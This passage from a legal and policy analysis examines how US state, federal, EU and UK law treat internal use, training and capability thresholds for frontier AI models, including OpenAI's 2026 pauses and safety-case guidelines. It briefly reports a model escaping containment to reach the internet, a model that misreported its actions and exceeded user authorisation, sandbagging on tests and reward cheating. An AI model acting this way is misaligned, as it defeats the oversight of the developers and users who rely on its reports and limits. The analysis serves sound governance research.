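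Congress could also drop the word "deployment." The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, copies much of SB 53 but would have a developer's framework cover the decision whether to use a model internally at all. This is clearer, but a company that gives its staff a new snapshot every few days would have to hold many reviews or find a way to review snapshots in groups.

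The unsold model is a frontier model under SB 53. If the firm earns more than $500 million a year from other products, it has to cover the model in its framework and send the confidential summaries. On any sensible reading, it should also have held a review before its engineers came to depend on the model. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't deployed the model. But if investors fund the firm entirely and it sells nothing, it isn't a large developer and has none of the duties on internal use. This is odd, because a company with no products is the most likely to keep its best model internal.

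### New York's two definitions and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a definition of deployment closer to SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's bill text defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) reports that a large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the definition included using a model, the ban also covered internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised it as a bar on risky model releases, which understates its scope.

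Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the changes largely align the law with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

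The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article. "Deploy" now has the same meaning as in California, and the ban is gone. The duties on internal use also nearly match California's, and "extensively" is again undefined. The unsold model would have counted as deployed under the December text from the day engineers used it for coding, but under the March text the firm has never deployed it.

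The two states also differ in smaller ways. A company in New York that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of the new state office that receives them, while in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself. New York also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is one of the few places where an American state attaches a condition to development itself, though the company only has to identify itself and pay its share of the office's costs.

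New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If the unsold model runs on servers in Virginia and one of the firm's engineers logs in from Manhattan, it's unclear whether the model is "operating" in New York. The same question came up with an engineer in Munich under the EU's AI Act. New York's wording may be a little broader, because "in whole or in part" suggests a model can operate in more than one place. If the law applies and the firm meets the revenue test, its duties are much the same as in California.

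Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the New York and California laws, with some additional requirements. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, and that Illinois adds audits. Illinois should therefore treat the firm with the unsold model the same way. The firm would have duties on internal use if it is large enough, but it would not have deployed anything.

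### Custody in the federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on the same day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It defines a covered developer as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including by taking steps to start a training run. Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the department its code, training data and model weights.

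The bill would also forbid a developer to deploy a system unless it had met those obligations. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that used its model only internally would not break this ban, even if it had ignored the programme. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them, so a company could still sell a model that performed very badly, at least until Congress passed a further law.

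The bill's penalty clause covers the duty to take part as well as the ban, so a company that hid an internal model could be fined every day. Kwon and Casper are therefore not quite right to conclude that the bill would have no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside a company. Their point about detection is stronger, because the department would have to know that the model existed before it could ask for anything.

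When a company sells access to a system through an API, the weights stay on its servers, so its lawyers could argue that the system never left its "custody". They would probably lose, since the definition lists selling and providing access separately from releasing, but a drafter could easily have avoided the argument. The bill also has no exception for outside evaluators. If the firm with the unsold model had stayed out of the programme, giving its one evaluator a login might have been an illegal deployment, even though five months of internal use would not have been.

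The firm could also argue that the bill does not apply to it, because a model it never sells isn't for use in interstate commerce. Kwon and Casper think internal research arguably counts. The firm's argument depends on the bill's wording, not on the limits of federal power. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because many such growers together affect the national market. Congress could surely cover an internal model that cost $170 million to train. But courts tend to read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", so the drafters would have been safer with the second phrase.

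The table shows which acts trigger duties under each law or bill. The entries for the three state laws assume that the firm is a large developer.

| Law or bill | Training | Internal use | Outside access or weight release | The unsold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown and safety protocol first | Assessment and safeguards first, with a ban if the risk is unreasonable | Same as internal use | Covered from before training |
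| SB 53 (California) | Incident reports and security for weights | Risk management, review before extensive use, confidential summaries | Public report | Duties on internal use, no public report |
| RAISE as amended (New York) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California | Public report | As in California, if the model has a link to New York |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus audits | Public report | Much as in California |
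| S.2938 (federal bill) | Duty to join the testing programme | Same duty, but no ban | Ban for developers outside the programme | Must join, if its use is "in commerce" |

### Pre-emption and the line between states and Washington

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The moratorium would have covered state rules on both models and their use. Hayden (2026) counts two failed attempts at pre-emption in Congress before the White House published a policy framework in March 2026 (*Patchwork or Consensus*). President Trump had promised that framework in an executive order the previous December. An executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, but it cannot cancel the state's laws.

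The 2026 framework divides authority differently from the moratorium. States would have to leave regulation of AI development to the federal government, because the administration regards development as inherently interstate, but they could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. According to Hayden, the administration singled out New York's RAISE Act as an example of the kind of law it wants to stop.

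a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes the constitutional argument for a similar division. It comes from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Perault writes for. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has done nothing. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. On a16z's view, states should regulate harmful uses within their own borders, such as fraud and discrimination, because that is where they can protect their residents. It argues that broader rules fall on small developers with no ties to the state, who cannot easily keep their products out of it.

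This argument has some merit when a law tells companies how to train their models. A company can sell different services in California and Texas, but it is unlikely to train a separate $170 million model for each. If California required a particular training method, every American would get a model trained that way. If New York required an incompatible method, the company could not comply with both laws. Kevin Frazier made the political version of this argument in testimony to a House subcommittee, warning that "parochial, unneighborly" state laws could stall AI development and that Americans would miss out on the benefits.

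The existing state laws require companies to describe their precautions, report incidents and send summaries, and a company can do this for several states without changing how it trains its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states around published safety frameworks, and KPMG thinks the common requirements could become a national standard in practice. The revenue test also exempts most startups from the duties on internal use.

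The Supreme Court has also made it harder to win a constitutional argument against state laws that affect business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all of the farms were in other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid just because it changes how people elsewhere do business. But the California law regulated sales within California. A state would be in a weaker position if it regulated a model that nobody in the state had ever used.

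The line between deployment and internal use matters for state power as well as for safety. California has an obvious interest in regulating a developer that sells access to Californians, and the sale happens on its territory. It has no such interest or local transaction when a Texas firm uses a model only on its own servers in Texas. SB 53 seems to cover that firm too, because its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California, but a court would probably read the law more narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem. New York explicitly limits its law to models with some link to the state, which may help it survive a challenge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

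If Congress barred states from regulating AI development, the hardest cases would again be about internal use. A company that wanted to avoid state law would argue that its engineers' daily work with an unreleased model was development, while the state would argue that it was use. If the company won, California could no longer enforce SB 53's duties on internal use, and New York could no longer enforce its own. Unless Congress had passed something like S.2938, the company would then not have to report what the model could do to either the state or the federal government.

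## Capability thresholds and the stage at which they apply

A company cannot be sure what a model can do until the model is at least partly trained, which makes it hard to write a law against developing a dangerous capability. If a legislature banned training any model that could break into well-defended networks, a company starting a training run would not know whether it was about to break the law, and could find out only after it had done so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a capability-based definition can work for rules that apply between training and release, but is difficult to use for rules on development.

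Legislators can avoid this problem by choosing something a company can measure in advance, such as the computation it plans to use, or by relying on a forecast of the model's capabilities. They can also divide the training run into steps, at each of which the company tests a snapshot of the model and may continue only if the results are acceptable.

### Four kinds of trigger

Training computation is a popular trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it fairly easily. But, like the ABM Treaty's limit on radars, it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes a discouraging precedent for how such limits become outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial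 computers soon passed the limit, the Clinton administration had to keep raising it, and eventually the measure itself became useless.

A trigger based on measured capability is closer to what legislators worry about. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined one class of models by their high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards. But the order didn't say how well a model had to perform, and a company could not have tested a model's performance before training it.

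SB 1047 shows how the choice of trigger affects which models a law covers as technology changes. The version that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The second test required a forecast of performance, and it would have covered more models as training became more efficient. Legislators later replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have covered fewer models as computation became cheaper. The unsold model costs about $170 million to train if a chip rents for $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, it would have cost about $83 million and fallen outside the bill.

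A developer's size, the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, is known before it trains anything, but it misses small companies with dangerous models.

The last option is to look at what the developer knows or intends. The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model, and SB 53 covers a developer that has started a training run and intends to use enough computation to meet the law's threshold. A prosecutor can use budgets and chip contracts to prove that a developer intended to use that much computation, but it is much harder to prove that the developer intended to create a dangerous capability. Many developers won't have that intention.

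Knowledge alone is a worse trigger because a company could avoid its duties by not testing. A legislature can reduce this problem by covering what a developer should have known, but a court would then have to decide which tests a careful company would have run. The Institute for Law & AI paper also considers a trigger based on what regulators know, as in American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. A model would count as frontier until regulators understood it well enough. This fits the concern about unforeseen abilities, but someone would still have to decide when that point had been reached.

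### Counting training computation

Developers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

A model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the same total as the unsold model. A smaller model with 30 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10^24. The total is a poor guide to a model's size, because a developer could also reach 1.2 × 10^26 with 100 billion active parameters and 200 trillion tokens. That model would need a fifth as much compute per token to run as the 500-billion-parameter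 model.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26. The larger model exceeds both thresholds and the smaller one exceeds neither. But the larger model is only 20% above California's threshold. Its developer could avoid SB 53 by training it on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, which would probably make little difference to what the model could do.

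Under both laws, compute used in later training counts toward the threshold along with compute from the first run. California's SB 53 includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model crosses California's threshold halfway through the second phase, when staff may already be using it.

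The AI Act's preamble counts the computation spent generating synthetic data, which is training text produced by another model, toward the total, while SB 53 doesn't mention such data. Suppose the larger model generates half of the smaller model's 20 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so this adds 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP, more than the smaller model's own training. If the smaller model's developer bought the text from another company, it might not know the size of the model that generated it, and so could not calculate its own total.

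| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 500 billion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 9.9 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 30 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| The same, with half the tokens from the larger model | 1.36 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

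Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the EU's condition, or of learning that it will. If 20,000 chips train the unsold model, as in the earlier calculation, the run passes 10^25 FLOP around day 15, passes 10^26 around day 145 and ends on day 174. But the firm knows from its plans that the run will pass both thresholds, so if it counts as a provider, the notification is due around the start of training. The Act also lets a provider argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but a provider that notifies on time would have to argue this before the model exists.

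The EU's threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users would not help the Commission assess a model that nobody outside the company can access.

### Distillation and heavier computation at use

A compute threshold works best when a model's abilities come mainly from its own training, but often they don't. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model can acquire much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. In the last row of the table, for example, the 30-billion-parameter model learns from one 17 times its size and remains far below California's threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model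 if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

A user can also get better results from a model by spending more computation when running it, either by letting it reason at length or by having it try the same task many times. Suppose the smaller model exploits a certain software flaw in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and the attacker can easily see which one worked. At a million tokens each, all 100 attempts would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than two millionths of the computation used to train the model. A regulator who knew only the training total could not tell that the model was dangerous.

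OpenAI has suggested measuring models by how well they perform instead of by how much computation went into them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

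Perplexity has an advantage for a rule on development because developers can predict it fairly well from smaller training runs, whereas specific skills, such as writing an exploit, can appear quite suddenly. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A compute threshold misses those gains too. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, and the proposal does not say who would enforce the levels.

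### Different duties at different levels

Companies have mostly written their own policies as a series of conditions. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place or delay deployment or development. People who disagree about how soon a capability will arrive can still agree on what a company should do when it does. A policy in this form can also permit an activity at one level of capability and stop it at the next.

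Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

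OpenAI generally requires safeguards before deployment at the High capability threshold and during development at the Critical threshold. A model that can help a hacker is dangerous mainly once hackers can use it, while one that can break into almost anything may be dangerous even before release, on the developer's own computers. At High, OpenAI also requires strong security during development, because someone could steal the weights. For cybersecurity, it requires protections against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal deployment. At Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

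If the firm with the unsold model followed this policy and rated the model High, it would need good security during training and further safeguards before giving most of its engineers access. It could skip the protections against outside misuse, since it would have no outside users. If it rated the model Critical, it would have to stop work until it had defined the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Observing the second condition requires using the model internally for those months. The company calls this condition a lagging indicator, and by the time it was met, the research would already have gone into a successor model.

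### GPT-6 Astra and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI slowed Astra's training because of this finding and the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier, in which Astra had played no part.

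OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In the meantime, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it isolated research workloads from the internet and from each other, and extended its monitoring to every run in which Astra used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored, which suggests that the overhead of safeguards during development is noticeable but not prohibitive.

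On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI had already restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements. It began releasing Astra two days after the designation, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

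Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The 2025 framework required a halt until the company had specified Critical safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and doesn't seem to have published a new version before the designation. Yet some Astra training and evaluation continued throughout, under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that in August it only suspected Critical capability, and that the new controls were the safeguards the rule called for. The rule doesn't require publication, so this is a reasonable defence. But it means OpenAI decided when the model had reached the threshold, what the standard was and whether the company had met it. A statute that adopted this wording would also need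 to give at least one of those decisions to someone else.

The next pause followed an accident rather than the discovery of a new capability. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A legislature could similarly require a company to stop when its containment fails. This rule would need no forecast or agreed test, but it would take effect only after something had gone wrong.

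In the same month, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which the company's head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base, so it barred release but not development. A compute threshold could not have singled out this model, because its faults were in its behaviour rather than its capabilities.

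### Safety cases for training

After the September accident, OpenAI proposed a rule for the training stage based on the safety case, an idea from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to both development and deployment. It defined deployment of a model to include "applying it to certain real-world tasks", so a company would also need a safety case before its staff used a model for ordinary work.

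OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities appear at each level and make a rigorous argument difficult. Requiring documentation before a run continues partly solves the timing problem, because the developer can test the half-trained model and use the results to judge whether the next few weeks of training are likely to be safe.

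The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would clean up training tasks so that models do not earn rewards by cheating, and would use unfinished versions of a model to attack the environment meant to contain it. They would also keep unalterable records of the model's actions.

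*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, also describes a procedure for disagreement. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in it and submits a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. These precautions are sensible, but every reviewer works for a company that loses money when training stops.

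The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pre-training or deployment. This limit makes sense for preventing accidents, because a model in pre-training only predicts text, while one in reinforcement learning may run code and use tools. It is less suitable for preventing theft, since the weights may already contain dangerous knowledge when reinforcement learning begins. A legislator who adopted the same limit would need to add a separate duty to protect the weights from the start of pre-training.

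OpenAI's policy of November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers the later stages. It distinguishes research, in which the company trains, tests and uses models inside isolated environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. External deployment comes last, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. By this definition, the firm with the unsold model had plainly deployed it internally, because its engineers were using it to change the company's working code, however much they also learned about the model. This test is easier to apply than one based on purpose, since an engineer can usually tell whether a model is inside an isolated environment.

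### What other developers have promised

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This promise restricts development more than most statutes do, but each company sets its own thresholds and no government enforces them.

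Early company policies were similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared all set conditions for halting both development and deployment, and called for tests during training as well as before and after release. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

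The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts its main checks before use rather than during training. Once a model reaches a relevant critical capability level, as defined in the framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For some levels concerning automated AI research, the review also comes before large-scale internal deployment. A Google model with dangerous cyber capabilities but little ability to do AI research might therefore go into wide internal use without such a review, although the framework also recommends security measures against theft.

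OpenAI's framework also has a competition clause, though it is narrower than Anthropic's. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Both clauses support the case for a legal threshold that applies to all developers. InfoCom reports that OpenAI made the same argument in its later proposal, after complaining that it had paused, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing what standards other laboratories applied.

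A company's actions can differ from what its policy requires. In 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Anthropic had weakened its policy on pauses, yet it postponed the first stage of training, which OpenAI's safety-case guidelines do not cover.

A promise also carries more legal weight if it is in the framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law in mind, covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. The rule about halting development at the Critical threshold is in the *Preparedness Framework*, and California would probably find it harder to enforce unless the *Frontier Governance Framework* incorporates it.

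### Safety margins and tests that understate ability

If a developer tests only occasionally, its model may pass a dangerous capability level between two tests. The usual remedy is a safety margin, in which the developer acts at a lower warning level so that safeguards are ready in time. Longer gaps between tests require a larger margin.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training computation doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective computation also counts gains from better methods. Anthropic's policy at the time called for tests at every fourfold increase. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured OpenAI's shorter interval, because models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully within a fivefold increase, and an equally important change might occur within a threefold one.

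The difference is large over a real training run. If the firm with the unsold model first tests it at 10^25 FLOP, on about day 15, and must test again each time compute doubles, further tests fall around days 29, 58 and 116, before the run ends on day 174. If it must test only at each fourfold increase, the only further test during the run falls around day 58. The firm would then train for the remaining 116 days, two thirds of the run, without testing the model. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework relies on judgement instead of a fixed interval. The company selects a checkpoint to test during development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

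Frequent tests help only if they reveal what the model can do. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later draw out more capability. It tests versions that rarely refuse, gives them the best tools available, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. The stage therefore affects the measurement, since a model that stays below a threshold when customers can only send it requests could exceed it once outsiders can retrain it.

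A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by designing tests to account for this or by assuming the model has the highest ability it plausibly might. According to Sharma's summary in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models may be safe in controlled tests and behave differently in wider use. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra discovered and used two more that nobody had known about.

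A law therefore has to decide who bears the uncertainty about a model's capabilities. If duties start only when a test demonstrates a dangerous capability, a company benefits from weak tests. If they start when the company "cannot rule out" the capability, as OpenAI put it in August 2026, the company has a reason to test thoroughly, but some harmless models will be subject to the duties for a while. Astra took 25 days to get from the first standard to the second, a modest delay for a model of that kind.

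The safeguards need a measurable standard too. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company doesn't specify how sure it has to be. In a test with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited requests, up from 59% for OpenAI's previous model. About one in 12 still got past the refusals, and although OpenAI has other filters behind them, the framework sets no number for judging whether that is sufficient.

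### Models that change between assessments

Most duties are written as if a model stays the same after its assessment, but companies keep altering the models they use internally. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February, while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may have quite different abilities. The company may also have made several versions for different teams without assessing any of them separately.

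State laws partly address this through quarterly summaries of internal risk and by requiring large developers to set criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice ties updates to events such as giving a model new tools or more computation when it runs. In both cases the company decides whether a change is material, so it can treat each small step as immaterial.

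If a company reassesses its model only when a single update raises its score on a cyber test by more than 5%, many smaller updates can add up to a large improvement without triggering a reassessment. For example, 60 daily updates that each raise the score by 1% would multiply it by 1.01^60, or about 1.8. The company could fix this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed instead of with the previous day's. It would then have to reassess the model after the fifth update.

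A test score also doesn't measure the risk from new permissions. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring reassessment when deployment conditions change significantly, for example when the company enables fine-tuning or publishes the weights. It has a looser rule for derived models: if the original was below the High threshold, a distilled or fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think it is significantly more capable. This is reasonable for most versions, but a company has little reason to suspect such an increase if it hasn't tested the new version. A version that began just below the threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it.

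The best schedule probably combines three triggers: a cumulative change in test scores, a new permission and a maximum time between assessments. The time limit catches changes that the other two miss, but three months is a long time for a model that the company updates daily. Over the five months that staff used the unsold model, a quarterly schedule would have produced one or perhaps two summaries, and the company could have trained dozens of versions between summaries.

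## Laws and proposals that prohibit creating a capability

The duties described so far mostly allow a company to build a dangerous model as long as it tests it, guards it and reports on it. A few laws and proposals instead prohibit building certain capabilities at all. The clearest enacted example is a British law on AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse.

### Britain's ban on image generators

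Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. Programs, electronic information and services all count as things, so model weights do too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Someone who retrains an image model for this purpose on their own computer commits the offence even if they never run the model or show it to anyone. None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU bans a model before anyone has run or shared it.

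AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain, but the models used to make them were not. According to the government's *child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), offenders take ordinary models, train them on large collections of abuse images or on the likeness of one child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page linking to models featuring 128 named victims. If the law covered only the images, the police could not act against someone selling a model until they linked the seller to an image.

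The offence depends on what somebody made the tool for, so an ordinary image model that could produce an abuse image isn't covered if nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse images. Section 72 has no exception for developers, however, so their protection comes from the words "for use". People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. There is no such defence for making one, presumably because a person who builds something for a purpose knows the purpose.

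The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 72 was not one of them, and as of 25 August the official text showed no start date for it.

A ban on abuse images makes it risky to check whether a model can produce them, because if it can, the test creates an illegal image. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed. Sections 111 and 112 of the Act therefore allow ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. These testers could examine a tool that someone may have built to make abuse images, or check whether an ordinary model can make them.

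The defence is available only once ministers have made regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorised particular testers. Ministers can attach conditions and charge fees. Parliament would not vote on each authorisation, because the Home Office expects the list of testers and the technical conditions to change. The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June. A company's testers might try to use the Act's separate defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but they would have to prove it at trial.

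The same Act contains a second offence with a different test. Section 99, in force since 29 June, covers making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images. A court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use, so a developer can't avoid liability by claiming to have intended another use. Defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. An app that advertises itself as a way to undress people in photographs would fail this test, and a general image model with good filters would probably pass. The test is harder to apply to a company that publishes an image model's weights knowing that many users will remove its filters.

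The list of offences that the testing defence can cover does not include section 99, although ministers can add it. For now, a tester who retrained a model to see how easily it would produce such images would have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, for example by keeping the retrained copy on an isolated machine.

### The EU's ban on similar systems

In July 2026 the EU added its own bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the bans cover placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It doesn't list development, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts most development before release. Training a model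 to make abuse images does not alone break the Act, but it would be an offence in Britain once the British offence is in force.

The ban on use closes part of this gap. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the ban probably doesn't apply to a man who uses his own model at home. Prosecuting him would have to rely on national criminal law on the images.

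The EU ban covers a wider range of tools than the British abuse-image offence. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it applies to systems designed for prohibited purposes and to some systems because of their outputs. The European Parliament's earlier text would have exempted developers and users with effective safety measures, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the final text specifies what triggers the ban in more detail than the Parliament's or the Council's version. Judging a system by its outputs is practical because the ban starts at release, when the company has a finished product it can test.

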